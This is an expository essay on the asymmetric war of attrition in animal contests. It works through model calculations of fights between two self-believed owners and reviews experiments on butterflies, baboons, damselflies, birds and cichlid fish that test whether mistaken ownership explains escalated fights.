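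The calculation below has the same structure but is an illustration, not Hammerstein and Parker's own solution. Both sides value the resource at V and lose at the same rate, so the length of a contest can be measured by what each side loses in it. Errors are two-sided, with each contestant misreading its role with probability ε. As in the Hawk–Dove version, an animal's opponent believes it holds the same role as that animal with probability

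q = 2ε(1 − ε).

In the first part of a contest, only self-believed intruders give up. Why would they stay at all? There is a small chance, q, that the opponent also takes itself for the intruder and is about to leave. Let G(t) be the share of self-believed intruders that have quit by the time each side has lost t. A self-believed intruder is indifferent between staying and leaving when its opponents, taken together, quit at the rate 1/V. This requires

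1 − qG(t) = e^(−t/V).

The last self-believed intruder has gone when G(t) reaches 1, which happens at

S = −V ln(1 − q).

Self-believed owners do better to stay until S. Their opponents are much more likely to be self-believed intruders, so they can expect opponents to quit at a rate above 1/V. Each moment of waiting therefore gains them more, on average, than it loses.

If neither side has left by S, both must be self-believed owners. From then on, they are in an ordinary war of attrition without roles. Each quits at rate 1/V, and the rest of the fight costs each side V/2 on average.

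With ε = 0.05, q is 0.095 and S is about 0.10V. In an ordinary contest, between one self-believed owner and one self-believed intruder, each side expends 0.05V on average. In a two-owner fight, each side expends an average of S + V/2, or about 0.60V, which is twelve times as much. In this model, even the shortest two-owner fight outlasts the longest ordinary contest. In about one two-owner fight in six, each side expends more than the resource is worth.

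| Error rate ε | Two-owner fights, share of contests | S | Average loss per side, ordinary contest | Average loss per side, two-owner fight | Ratio | Two-owner fights, share of all losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.002V | 0.001V | 0.50V | 502 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.02V | 0.01V | 0.52V | 52 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.10V | 0.05V | 0.60V | 12 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 0.20V | 0.10V | 0.70V | 7 | 43% |
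| 0.2 | 16.0% | 0.39V | 0.18V | 0.89V | 5 | 50% |

As errors become rarer, so do two-owner fights, but each side still loses about V/2 in such a fight. Losses in ordinary contests shrink, because a contestant that believes it is the intruder has less and less reason to wait. This matches Parker and Rubenstein's description of very rare mistakes in both roles, which leave the convention basically intact but give the retreating side "infinitesimal tendencies" to persist. The ratio in the table therefore grows without limit, even though the two-owner fights also get slightly shorter.

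The convention is still worth having. At ε = 0.05, the average payoff is 0.43V per contest, compared with 0.5V without errors and zero in a war of attrition that ignores roles. When the contest starts, the expected payoff is 0.85V for a self-believed owner and zero for a self-believed intruder.

If V/K is exactly equal for the two roles, this solution is an equilibrium but not an ESS. A mutant could sometimes stay past S when it believes it is the intruder, and quit sooner after S when it believes it is the owner. It would break even against the rest of the population and do better against its own kind, so it could spread. If V/K is even slightly higher for owners, staying past S as a self-believed intruder loses on average, and the solution is stable. The table assumes that owners have a higher V/K, but by too little to change the figures.

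That fits Parker's own view. In Grodwohl and Parker, Parker recalls being ambivalent about whether an arbitrary asymmetry can settle a contest. Parker accepts the proof that it can in Hawk–Dove, but thinks the work with Rubenstein showed that it cannot in a war of attrition when individuals can assess payoffs accurately.

### Why neither side gives up sooner

At the start of the example with ε = 0.05, a self-believed owner has good reason to expect a short contest, because it is right about its role 95 per cent of the time and its opponent will probably leave very soon. The chance that the opponent is another self-believed owner rises from 9.5 per cent at the start to only about 18 per cent halfway to S, and passes 50 per cent after about nine tenths of the time to S.

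After S, each contestant can be sure that the other also claims to be the owner. One of them is wrong, and since either is equally likely to have made the error, each now has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. The cue that normally ends the contest is therefore useless. Past losses don't affect what each should do next, so the two are in the same position as animals that never had a convention.

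The contrast is even sharper when only intruders mistake their role. An intruder that knows its role then always faces an animal that believes it is the owner, so it has no reason to wait. S is therefore zero, and ordinary contests don't reduce either side's payoff. Two-owner fights reduce each side's payoff by V/2 on average, however often intruders misread their role.

Selection does not shorten these wasteful fights because, as in any war of attrition, an animal cannot gain by quitting sooner than the rest. If every self-believed owner quit sooner, all would be better off, but mutants that stayed longer would then spread.

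Parker and Rubenstein report that selection for better role assessment gets stronger as assessment improves, though it is weak when the two roles are similar. The same pattern appears in the example, where an animal that lowers its own error rate by one percentage point gains about 0.0008V per contest when the population's error rate is 0.4, and 0.0024V when it is 0.05. The gain is larger in the second case because reading a role correctly is worth more when opponents also read theirs correctly. Selection should therefore keep making two-owner fights rarer without making them much shorter, unless better assessment has drawbacks of its own.

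The figure of V/2 is most credible when mistakes are uncommon but still regular, because the strength of selection on the reserve strategy is proportional to the frequency of two-owner fights. At ε = 0.001, the strategy is used in only one contest in a thousand, and in a small population, chance could easily outweigh such weak selection. If mistakes almost never happen, the reserve strategy can drift again, and a two-owner fight could be much shorter or much longer.

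The figures also measure losses rather than duration. If losses build up slowly during early display and faster later, the twelvefold difference in average losses at ε = 0.05 corresponds to a smaller difference in duration. If most of the losses come early, the difference in duration is larger. An observer who times a real fight would need to know how losses build up before comparing it with the table.

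The asymmetric war of attrition also assumes, as Oxford University Press notes, that contestants cannot vary the intensity of their display or how often they repeat it, and that they can judge each other in advance from cues that predict the winner. Energy reserves, physical condition and motivation are often hard to judge that way. In some later models, a contestant does not assess its opponent and quits after using a certain fraction of its energy. Such a limit would cut off the long tail of the exponential distribution, so very long two-owner fights would be less common than in the example. Parker and Rubenstein also considered contestants that learn their roles only by fighting. Such learning can shorten contests when each round is informative.

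### When both sides agree on who is weaker

Economists use the war of attrition to study strikes, lobbying and competition between firms in shrinking industries. Some of their models predict almost no fighting. In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), each player knows how much it values the prize but has only a probability distribution for the other's value. A player's perceived strength depends on the distribution its opponent has for its value, especially on how likely very high values are. If the game has a deadline, even a small difference in perceived strength makes the player that seems weaker concede quickly. As the deadline moves towards infinity, the concession becomes instant.

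In an earlier version, *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) stresses that the player that seems weaker almost always leaves at the start, even if it values the prize more. Applied to ownership, this means that if both sides believe owners tend to value their territories slightly more than intruders do, an intruder could leave at once even when it values the territory more than the owner it has met.

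A simplified example shows how so small a difference can have such a large effect. In it, the intruder values the prize at 1 and the owner values it at 1.1, both values are known, costs are equal, and each contestant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of never being able to quit. The intruder is willing to stay only if the owner quits at a rate of 1, and the owner is willing to stay only if the intruder quits at a rate of 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

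At these rates, every owner that can quit has done so by the time each side has lost 6.9. Intruders quit more slowly and would take until 7.6. But no intruder that can quit will stay past 6.9, because the only owners left by then never give up. For all of these to be gone by then, intruders must leave at the very start in 47 per cent of contests.

If contestants that can never quit are rarer, the contest could go on for longer, and the gap between the two sides grows. Intruders leave at once in 72 per cent of contests when the chance of being unable to quit is one in a million, and in 92 per cent when it is one in a trillion. So when the two sides are nearly equal, the share of intruders that leave at once approaches 100 per cent only slowly as that chance shrinks. Myatt makes the same point in the 2005 paper, where fighting occurs if the players are close to symmetric and the chance of being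 unable to quit, or whatever else makes the equilibrium unique, is not negligible.

All of this assumes that the two sides agree on who is weaker. In Myatt's 2005 model, it is common knowledge which distribution each player's value comes from. The assumption fails for two self-believed owners, because each thinks it is the stronger side and expects the other to know it.

If each side follows the stronger side's plan from the illustration, neither leaves at the start and both quit at a rate of 1. Apart from the very rare pairs in which neither can quit, the fight costs each side 0.5 on average, half of what the prize is worth to the intruder. When the two agree on who should leave, the average cost is about 0.28 if the chance of being unable to quit is one in a thousand, and 0.04 if it is one in a trillion. The cost of the disputed contest stays at about 0.5 in both cases. This calculation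 extends the economic model and is not one of its results, but it leads to the same conclusion as the biological example. Agreement on who should leave keeps contests short, and without it the two sides fight a war of attrition between equals.

Long fights can have causes other than disagreement about roles. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee (2006) begin by asking why the weaker player does not concede immediately. In their model, a side wins the war by winning a series of battles. The two sides fight to the end in one kind of equilibrium and stop fighting in the other. In Nalebuff and Riley's model, private information alone produces occasional serious challenges, because a contestant in the role that usually yields may value the prize unusually highly and hold out longer than most.

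### How far the predictions depend on assumptions

Myatt's result depends on the equilibrium being unique. Without a deadline or similar addition, a war of attrition with private values has infinitely many equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley proved this for two groups of contestants that differ in some visible way, even if the difference has no effect on payoffs. The two groups behave alike in some equilibria, while in others one group is aggressive and the other gives way quickly.

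In Nalebuff and Riley's main example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, a contestant that values the prize at 0.5 holds out until it has lost 0.19. In one of the asymmetric equilibria, a contestant with the same value holds out until it has lost 0.29 if it belongs to the first group and 0.12 if it belongs to the second. Nalebuff and Riley then add a small chance that an animal is enraged and never gives in. This leaves only one equilibrium. If the two groups have the same distribution of values, it is the symmetric one, in which the visible difference between the groups doesn't affect how long a contestant holds out.

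Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, examine when two common additions of this kind work. The first is a chance that some players fight forever. The second makes the winner bear part of the loss it would have suffered by fighting as long as it had planned, which discourages extreme threats. They prove that the two are mathematically equivalent and that both select a single equilibrium if and only if there is an upper limit to how much a player can value the prize.

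If there is no upper limit, many equilibria remain. With exponentially distributed values, for example, a player with value v holds out until γv²/2 in one role and v²/(2γ) in the other, where γ can be any positive number. A player in the aggressive role persists nine times as long as one with the same value in the passive role if γ = 1/3, and a hundred times as long if γ = 1/10. With Pareto-distributed values, the equilibria differ in the share of one side's players that concede immediately, which can be anything from none to nearly all.

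This is hard to reconcile with Myatt's 2005 model with a deadline, which explicitly assumes values without an upper limit. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero say that Myatt obtains a single equilibrium for general distributions, including with players that fight forever, and that their own work has a different focus. That does not explain why the two analyses seem to disagree about unbounded values. The disagreement may matter little for animals, since a territory or mate can add only a limited number of offspring, but a model that uses an exponential distribution for convenience could still give a misleading answer.

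The choice of equilibrium also affects how long two self-believed owners fight. Suppose owners have the aggressive role in the exponential case, and mistakes are too rare to change anyone's strategy. Two animals that both act as owners would then fight until their losses were, on average, three times as high as in the symmetric equilibrium at γ = 1/3, and ten times as high at γ = 1/10. The figure of V/2 therefore depends on both sides putting the same known value on the resource. If values are private, two populations with the same range of values and the same error rate could have two-owner fights of very different lengths, depending on which equilibrium each population is in.

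## What happens when an experimenter creates two owners?

Fights between two animals that both believe they own a site are rare in nature, and observers usually don't know how each animal came to hold it. An experimenter can produce such fights by controlling which animal occupies a place and when. To show that the double claim lengthens the fight, the experimenter also needs ordinary contests from the same population for comparison, enough pairs that one odd fight doesn't determine the result, and a way to rule out the effects of catching and handling the animals. Most of the best-known experiments lack at least one of these.

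### Two swallowtails on one hilltop

Gilbert's swallowtail experiment is the most famous of these experiments and probably the least documented. Maynard Smith and Parker knew of it only from Gilbert himself. In their account, each male spent the days when it was away from the hilltop in the dark, so neither could see that another male was using the place. The two males eventually fought until one withdrew.

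That account describes one pair. In *Ownership and trade from evolutionary games*, Yee (2003), who was in touch with Gilbert, describes a series of tests on randomly chosen pairs. On its own days, each male chased off every visiting male without much resistance. The two holders then fought for "many minutes" and seriously injured each other.

According to Yee, Gilbert wanted to choose between two explanations of why other males so rarely displace the male on a hilltop. Hilltop males might be the strongest, and other males might recognise this and keep away. Or males might defer to whichever was there first. The random choice of males is more direct evidence on this question than the long fight. If only unusually strong males can hold a hilltop, two males picked at random should not both have held one against every challenger. The first-comer rule predicts the long fight, but two equally strong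 males might also fight for a long time.

Gilbert never published the work. Yee reports, citing Gilbert, that a virus killed the butterflies before the study was complete. In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *The War of Attrition game in Papilio zelicaon*, Maynard Smith recalled learning of it at a seminar in Austin, Texas. Maynard Smith had just presented the ownership game and added that animals did not, of course, really behave like that, when Gilbert stood up and described the butterflies. In this version, one male had the hilltop on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and the other on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and Gilbert released both on the Sunday. In Web of Stories' *Larry Gilbert and Nick Davis*, Maynard Smith recalls that he always had to quote the work "as an anecdote". Colleagues at Sussex called Gilbert "John's imaginary biologist" until they met Gilbert.

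The two schedules differ slightly. Two weeks of strict alternation would give each male seven days on the hilltop, while one week of the later version would give each male three. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but it is typical of a result known only from retellings. None of the accounts gives the number of pairs or the measured length of either the fight or an ordinary contest.

The injuries are also surprising. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, a review of butterfly contests, notes that butterflies have no weapons and that males in most species circle and chase each other without touching. The review also cites a report of males of another swallowtail, *Papilio homerus*, clashing in the air, so the injuries are not implausible. But nobody has described them, so it is hard to say how far the fight resembles the injurious escalation of Hawk–Dove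 and how far it was an endurance contest that left both males worn and torn.

Some support comes from related species. Yee mentions that Robert Lederhouse made similar observations on a close relative of Gilbert's butterfly. Takeuchi's review lists a study by Lederhouse of *Papilio polyxenes*, another swallowtail, in which owners and intruders did not differ in size. The lack of a size difference fits deference to the first arrival better than a contest of strength, although size is only one part of fighting ability.

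### Owners that come back

Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons covers both conditions needed for a comparison, but in different settings. In the enclosure tests, where one male had already spent 15 minutes with the female, the roles were clear and the males did not fight.

Maynard Smith and Parker, drawing on Kummer's book *Primate Societies* (1971), report that if someone removes a male from its wild troop, one or more other males take over its females. When the original male returns, the males fight to settle ownership. Maynard Smith and Parker call this procedure analogous to Gilbert's, but don't report how many removals there were, how long the fights lasted or how many each side won.

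The analogy is loose. Gilbert's butterflies each had no sign of a rival, so at least one of them was arguably mistaken. A returning baboon can see its females with another male, so neither male need be mistaken about what has happened. They may fight because one was there first and the other is there now. Besides the clarity of the roles, the troop and the enclosure also differ in what the males could lose. A 15-minute-old pair bond is probably worth less than a group of females a male has held for a long time, and under almost any theory a male with more to lose should fight harder.

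Nick Davies did nearly the same manipulation on butterflies and got the opposite result. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the study in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. It took about five weeks in the summer of 1976, in Wytham Woods near Oxford. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. Other males patrol the canopy and sometimes fly down. When one reaches an occupied sunspot, the two circle each other in a spiral flight, and the visitor returns to the canopy within a few seconds.

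Davies first had to show that the visitors wanted the sunspots, since some biologists at the time thought that these flights merely spaced the males out. Davies netted the owners, and each time a newcomer settled in the vacant sunspot and began to defend it. When Davies released the original owner, the newcomer always won, even when it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the sunspot for several hours.

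Davies had instead expected a butterfly that had been in a sunspot for only a minute to be easy to remove. He got the idea for the experiment from pied wagtails, which leave their territories to feed and return from time to time to chase off strangers. He suspected that they did this because a stranger becomes harder to evict as it gets to know the place, and he expected the same of butterflies.

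Removing an owner and then returning it produced fights in baboons but almost none in speckled wood butterflies. If speckled woods treat the current occupant as the owner, the returning male was an intruder, and the contest had only one owner. Whether the manipulation creates a two-owner fight therefore depends on which past events the animals use to settle ownership, and the experimenter learns this only from the result.

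To check whether capture had weakened the returning males, Davies netted other owners and released them onto sunspots that were still empty, and they quickly took up their territories again. This shows that they could fly and still wanted the sunspot, but not that they could have won a contest. Leimar and McNamara report that in later studies of the same species, returning owners usually did regain their sunspots. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, conclude that residency is not an arbitrary cue in speckled woods.

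### Two speckled woods in one sunspot

To create two owners, Davies tried to slip a second male into a sunspot without the first noticing. This was very difficult because the resident usually spotted the new male during the release and chased it away. Davies remembers succeeding only about five times. When the two males eventually met, they had what Davies calls "an extraordinarily escalated fight". Davies compares them to two people heading for the same parking space at the same moment.

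This experiment is better than Gilbert's in several respects. Davies watched many ordinary contests in the same wood during the same summer, which gives a standard of comparison. The release of former owners also serves, perhaps by accident, as a control for handling. In both tests, a male that had just been in a net met a male that was already in the sunspot. The contest was short when the netted male met the occupant at once and long when it had time to settle first, so netting alone can't easily explain the difference.

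The second male had also been in the sunspot only briefly, so it had little time to learn anything useful about the place, whereas each of Gilbert's swallowtails had spent days on its hilltop. Davies adds that the place itself keeps changing, because the sunspot moves across the woodland floor during the day and a male that follows it travels 20 or 30 metres. A mistake about roles explains a long fight after so short a stay more easily than a large difference in the value the territory had gained.

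The experiment produced few cases, and those may not have been typical. It worked only when the resident failed to notice another butterfly being released into its sunspot. Those residents may have been unusually slow to react, or their sunspots unusually large or cluttered, and either might affect the outcome of a later contest.

Davies also didn't record which male won, because the pairs flew out of sight and Davies did not follow them. Davies told Sridhar that this was embarrassing in hindsight. The winner would have been useful to know, because if the first arrival usually won, something about being first must still have mattered after the second male had settled. But five fights were too few to answer the question. Even if the first male had won all five, chance could have explained it, since five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in sixteen.

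### What decides a fight between two residents

If both animals are residents, residency can't decide the contest, so it has to end some other way. Damselflies provide the best evidence on how. In *Calopteryx maculata*, males defend territories over water where females come to lay eggs, and residents normally keep their territories when intruders arrive. Jonathan Waage (1988), in *Confusion over residency and the escalation of damselfly territorial disputes*, linked the species' occasional long fights to confusion about which male is the resident.

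Marden and Waage (1990), in *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, deliberately created that situation to find out who wins. They took 13 pairs of neighbouring males and made both males in each pair residents of the same territory. Prolonged, escalated contests followed. They compared the winner and loser of each contest in body size, physical features that affect flight, and remaining fat after the contest. Fat was more often correlated with winning than size or the flight features were.

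The likely reason is that males rarely feed on their territories, so a male in a long contest burns fat that it cannot replace until it leaves. If an intruder retreats at once, neither male uses enough fat for the difference in their reserves to matter, but if both behave as residents, the contest can continue until one runs low. Fat is lowest in immature and older males and highest in young males that have just arrived at the water, so such a young male should have an advantage in a long fight even though it has never held a territory.

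Marden and Waage found the same pattern in 11 natural contests in which a persistent intruder had displaced a resident. They suggest that a large fat reserve may allow some males, especially young ones, to overcome the resident's usual advantage. Worthen and Harrell, summarising work on the species, likewise say that younger mature males with more fat are generally more likely to acquire and hold territories. An intruder with enough fat may therefore benefit from persisting even if it knows it is the intruder, so a long damselfly fight does not necessarily mean that the males are confused about ownership.

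The fat result calls for some caution because Marden and Waage measured fat at the end of the contest. If both males burned it at the same rate, the winner must have started with more. But if the loser had been flying harder, part of its deficit was a result of the fight and not the cause of its defeat.

Second, the samples are small, which matters most for the traits that seemed to have no effect. In a simple tally of 13 fights, the male with the advantage in a trait has to win at least 11 for the result to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If larger males won 70 per cent of such fights, a tally of 13 would have only about a one-in-five chance of reaching that threshold. The study is therefore decent evidence that fat matters, but much weaker evidence that size does not.

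The long fights also suggest that the males could not judge each other's fat well, at least at the start, which is plausible because fat is stored inside the body. A minute of flying uses a larger share of a lean male's reserves than of a fat male's, so if both males value the territory equally, the fat male has the higher V/K and can fight for longer. If they could judge each other's fat in advance, the lean male would do best to leave straight away.

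Fat does not decide aerial fights in every insect. Takeuchi's review lists six butterfly species in which researchers compared the fat reserves of owners and intruders. Owners had more fat in one species, less in another, and did not differ significantly from intruders in the other four. These studies mostly compared males that hold territories with males that do not, so fat could still decide the rare fight between two residents, even in a species where it does not predict which males become residents.

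In shrews, the deciding factor seems to have been the value of winning. Resident shrews usually attack strangers of their own species and drive them out, although residents have lost in some laboratory tests. *A payoff asymmetry in resident–resident disputes between shrews*, by Christopher Barnard and C. A. J. Brown (1984), reports that when both shrews were residents, they differed in what they stood to gain. Such a difference affects V, whereas a difference in fat reserves between damselflies affects K. Either can decide a fight between two residents with equal claims to a place.

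The experiments with the clearest manipulations compare as follows.

| Experiment | How two animals came to hold one resource | Number of cases | Ordinary contests for comparison | Two-owner contests | What decided them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilbert, swallowtails | Alternate days on one hilltop | One pair or several, depending on the account | Brief, not timed | "Many minutes", with injuries | Unknown |
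| Kummer, baboons in troops | Removal and return of a male | No count in Maynard Smith and Parker | Enclosure tests, no fight | Fights, not timed | Unknown |
| Davies, speckled woods | Unnoticed release into an occupied sunspot | About five | A few seconds, same wood and summer | Much longer | Not recorded |
| Marden and Waage, damselflies | Neighbours made residents of one territory | 13 pairs | 11 natural takeovers, also escalated | Prolonged | Mainly fat reserves |

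Only Davies's experiment compares the length of two-owner fights with the length of ordinary contests in the same population. Marden and Waage compared winners with losers. Their natural contests can't serve as a baseline for duration because they selected contests in which the intruder had persisted and won.

### How long should the fights have lasted?

In the worked example of the asymmetric war of attrition, if 5 per cent of animals misread their role, each side loses about twelve times as much in a two-owner fight as in an ordinary contest. If losses build up at a steady rate, the fight also lasts about twelve times as long. So if an ordinary spiral flight takes four seconds, a two-owner flight should average about 50 seconds. It should average about three and a half minutes if only 1 per cent of animals misread their role, and more than half an hour if one in a thousand does.

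All of these would count as much longer than usual, as would almost any other result Davies or Gilbert might have seen. Nobody has measured how often speckled woods or swallowtails misread their role, so a theorist could choose an error rate to fit nearly any ratio between about 5 and 500. If only intruders can be wrong, ordinary contests take no time in the model, so it gives no ratio. The experiments support the prediction that two-owner fights last longer, but they do not test the size of the effect.

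Five fights are too few to estimate the error rate closely, even with precise timing. In the model, two self-believed owners quit at random, so the lengths of their fights vary widely, and about one in seven should last more than twice the average. If Davies's five fights had averaged exactly twelve times the length of an ordinary one, the true average could still plausibly lie anywhere between about 6 and 37 times the ordinary length, which corresponds to error rates from roughly 14 per cent down to 1.4 per cent. This calculation ignores the short opening phase in which self-believed intruders leave.

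Ordinary contests also vary in length. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed contests between males of Davies's species at 24 frames a second. Flights averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. After a week's activity, the average fell to 10 seconds, according to a quotation from the study in the Irish Times' *Another Life*. A flight of about a minute would have been extraordinary in Wytham Woods, but it was normal at the start of this study, even though no one had put two owners in one sunspot.

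Davies thinks that contests in Wytham were short because sunspots were plentiful there. Vacancies came up so often that most of the canopy males eventually got a sunspot, which Davies compares to seats on a bus. An intruder had little reason to fight for a place when another would soon be free. Where sunspots are scarcer, contests last longer. In the model, a lower V shortens every kind of contest, so a difference in length between two-owner fights in one wood and ordinary contests in another could be due entirely to a difference in V. Even within one wood, the experimenter would need to time both kinds of contest in the same few days, because average durations fell so quickly in Wickman and Wiklund's study.

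Marden and Waage found that the male with more fat often won the damselfly fights. This is a different problem for the model, which assumes that the opponents are equal and luck decides the winner. How long a male persists must depend at least partly on its condition, as it does in the later models with a limit on energy use.

Their title calls these fights energetic wars of attrition, and the importance of fat fits that description. It would also fit sequential assessment, in which the males gradually judge each other and the weaker one leaves once it recognises that it is weaker. Takeuchi's review explains how the two models differ. In both, a contest lasts longer when the loser is stronger. Under sequential assessment, it is also shorter when the winner is stronger, because the difference between the males becomes obvious sooner. In a war of attrition, a stronger winner does not shorten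 the contest, because the loser leaves when it reaches its own limit, regardless of its opponent's reserves. A test therefore needs the length of each fight and the fat reserves of both males, and 13 pairs would be a small sample for separating the effect of the loser's reserves from that of the winner's.

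## Do the long fights come from mistaken ownership or from something else?

In a two-owner experiment, both animals have spent time on the site before they meet. That time may make each act as the owner, but a long fight has at least three other possible explanations.

One explanation other than mistaken ownership is that a site becomes worth more to an animal the longer it stays, so two animals that have both settled there each have a lot to fight for.

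Another possible explanation is strength. An animal that held a territory before the experiment probably defended it against rivals, so it may simply be a good fighter. If the newcomer is about as good, the fight will be long.

The last explanation applies mainly to butterflies. The entomologist Tsuyoshi Takeuchi argues that two males circling each other may not recognise the encounter as a contest, because each is chasing the other as a possible mate.

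The four explanations predict different outcomes when an experimenter removes an owner, lets a newcomer settle for varying lengths of time, and then returns the owner.

| Explanation | Effect of a longer stay by the newcomer | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken ownership | More escalation once the newcomer acts as owner, less if the former owner stops doing so | Either, if both act as owners |
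| Rising value | Most escalation when the site is worth about the same to both | The newcomer, more and more often |
| Fighting ability | Little change, unless possession or captivity affects strength | The stronger animal, usually the former owner |
| Mistaken courtship | Longer chases as the newcomer gets used to the site | Whichever is slower to flee |

### Great tits that came back

Krebs (1982), in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs of great tits from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. Contests between the former residents and their replacements were longer, and more often physical, than those between neighbours or between residents and ordinary intruders. Escalation rose and then fell as the replacements spent longer on the territory. They also won more often with time, reaching 90 per cent of contests after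 several days.

Krebs attributed this to a difference in payoffs. Defending a territory against the neighbours may be harder for a new pair than for an established one, and if it gets easier as the new pair settles in, the territory becomes worth more to them. This would also explain the peak. The former residents have more to gain at first and the replacements have more to gain after several days, so in between, neither side has a clear reason to leave first.

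Strength does not explain the pattern well. If residents held their territories because they were better fighters, they should have beaten replacements as easily after several days as after one, unless captivity had weakened them.

Role errors can produce the same pattern as changes in value, however. Suppose the newcomer acts as the owner with probability a and the former owner does so with probability b. The two are equally strong, and each has an even chance whenever both act alike. A two-owner fight then happens with probability ab, and the newcomer gets the territory with probability (1 + a − b)/2. With some invented values for a and b, this gives:

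| Stage | a | b | Two-owner fights | Newcomer gets the territory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% | 50% |
| Late | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 90% |

Escalation reaches a peak, and replacements eventually win 90 per cent of the time, although the value of the territory never changes. The former owner may lose because its claim fades while it is away, as the mistaken-ownership explanation holds, or because the newcomer's stake grows, as the rising-value explanation holds. Krebs's results fit both explanations, because the longer the former owners were away, the longer the newcomers had been in possession.

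*Dominance, prior occupancy and Winter residency in the great tit (Parus major)* (1990), an aviary study of the same species, has the same problem. It removed dominant birds and later returned them. Dominance reversed only once, but subordinates won a larger share of encounters the longer the dominant bird had been away.

### Separating absence from possession

Beletsky and Orians (1989), in *Territoriality among male red-winged blackbirds*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They worked on marshes in Washington State early in the breeding season, before nesting, so no male had offspring at stake. In one group, they removed the first replacement males two days before releasing the original owners. New males moved in, so owners that had been away for about a week faced males that had held the territory for at most two days.

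| Former owner's time away | Replacement's time on the territory | Former owners that regained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 49 hours | Up to 48 hours | 50 of 55 (91%) |
| 7 days | 6 to 7 days | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 6 to 7 days | 1 to 2 days | 8 of 11 (73%) |

Most owners did not lose their territories just because they had been away for a long time. The males in the last two rows had been away for about the same time, so a claim that weakens with absence cannot explain why one group did so much better.

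Males held captive for about a week lost an average of 4.6 grams, about 6 per cent of their weight, and their testosterone fell. But eight males that had failed to regain their territories were back to 97 per cent of their original weight within three or four days of release. Former owners also kept challenging their replacements for weeks. When Beletsky and Orians later removed 14 of the replacements, six of the original owners had their territories back by the next morning. These six could still hold a territory, even though they had been unable to take it from a male that had been there for a week.

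Mistaken ownership between equals does not fit this result well. If both males acted as owners, each should have won about half the time, and the chance of the former owners winning four or fewer times out of 25 would be about 1 in 2,200. The obvious candidate explanation is that the territory was worth more to the replacements, as Beletsky and Orians concluded. Another possibility is that possession changed the replacements. Male blackbirds with territories have more testosterone than males without, so a week in possession might make a male more willing to fight, even if the territory is worth no more to him.

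The experiment measured which male got the territory, not how long the males fought, so it is only indirect evidence about escalation. Few of the males that had been away for a week and faced long-term replacements returned immediately. The replacements usually chased those few off quickly, whereas two males that both act as owners should have had a long fight.

### Fish that fought harder without winning more

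O'Connor, Reddon and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation but not body size influences territorial contest dynamics*, measured fights in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. It lives in permanent groups, each with one dominant breeding pair and up to 20 helpers. Divers caught the breeding male, kept it in a covered bucket nearby for about 4.5 or 20 hours, and then returned it. In most cases, a male from outside the group (a "usurper") had moved in by then.

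In the study's statistical model, contests after the longer removals were about twice as long, and usurpers were about twice as aggressive. The males also locked jaws and pushed more than three times as often. The original residents' aggression did not change detectably. Relative size had no detectable effect on the fights, but the males were so similar in size that the study could hardly have found one.

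Longer possession therefore led to harder fighting, as both rising value and mistaken ownership predict. But all the fights after long removals took place in the morning and all those after short ones in the afternoon, when this species feeds less. The longer stay in the bucket may also have given the original males time to recover from capture. O'Connor and colleagues doubt that either difference explains much, because only the usurpers became more aggressive. They did not know when each usurper had arrived, so the removal time is only an upper limit on its time in possession.

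Usurpers won 24 of the 32 fights, and removal time did not predict the winner. In another 32 cases the original male fled without a fight, and the researchers excluded these because handling might have frightened him. If these cases count as wins for the usurpers, they kept 42 of 48 territories after short removals and 14 of 16 after long ones, which is seven eighths in both groups. Longer possession changed how hard the males fought, but apparently not who ended up with the territory. This fits poorly with the value explanation, although usurpers were already winning so often that a modest increase would not show up in 16 cases.

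Other results from the same study do suggest that a territory's value affects how hard males fight for it. Males that had only one territory were about twice as aggressive on their return as males that had several. Both had owned the disputed site, so a difference in role cannot explain this. But males did not fight harder over larger groups or larger females, which should be worth more, though group size and female size varied little between territories.

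Ownership and value may also matter at different points in a contest. O'Connor and colleagues cite work on a parasitoid wasp in which the host's value did not affect who won contests between owners and intruders, but did predict the winner once the researchers controlled for ownership. As with the shrews, value seems to matter most when ownership cannot settle the contest. Mistaken ownership could then explain why two animals start fighting when one would normally leave, and value or strength could determine who wins and how long the fight lasts.

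### Who wins and who is willing to fight

The cichlid results show why it matters to count the encounters that never became fights. Kokko and colleagues argue that most field studies cannot test the theory because they record only who wins, whereas the models predict whether an animal will attack or retreat, which the team calls its motivation. An intruder with no other chance to breed might attack every owner it meets and usually lose. An observer who recorded only the winners would wrongly conclude that intruders respect ownership.

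An analysis can also make ownership look far less important than it is by leaving out encounters in which the intruder simply retreats. In one study of another cichlid, these encounters made up 95 per cent of the total, and the analysis excluded them all. But counting every retreat would overstate ownership's importance, because some animals that enter a territory never meant to challenge for it. Kokko and colleagues want researchers to estimate what fraction of encounters lead to a challenge. They also propose a standard method for measuring how much differences between owners and intruders matter where a convention already exists.

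Their argument matters most for the speckled wood butterfly, where biologists still disagree about whether there is any convention to misread. Davies found that the current occupant of a sunspot always won. But Wickman and Wiklund saw 17 cases in which an owner left for a few minutes, a newcomer landed in the sunspot, and the owner took it back. They concluded that prior ownership did not settle these contests. The 17 cases rule out a convention that always favours the current occupant, but not one that favours the earlier occupant, which would have produced the same results.

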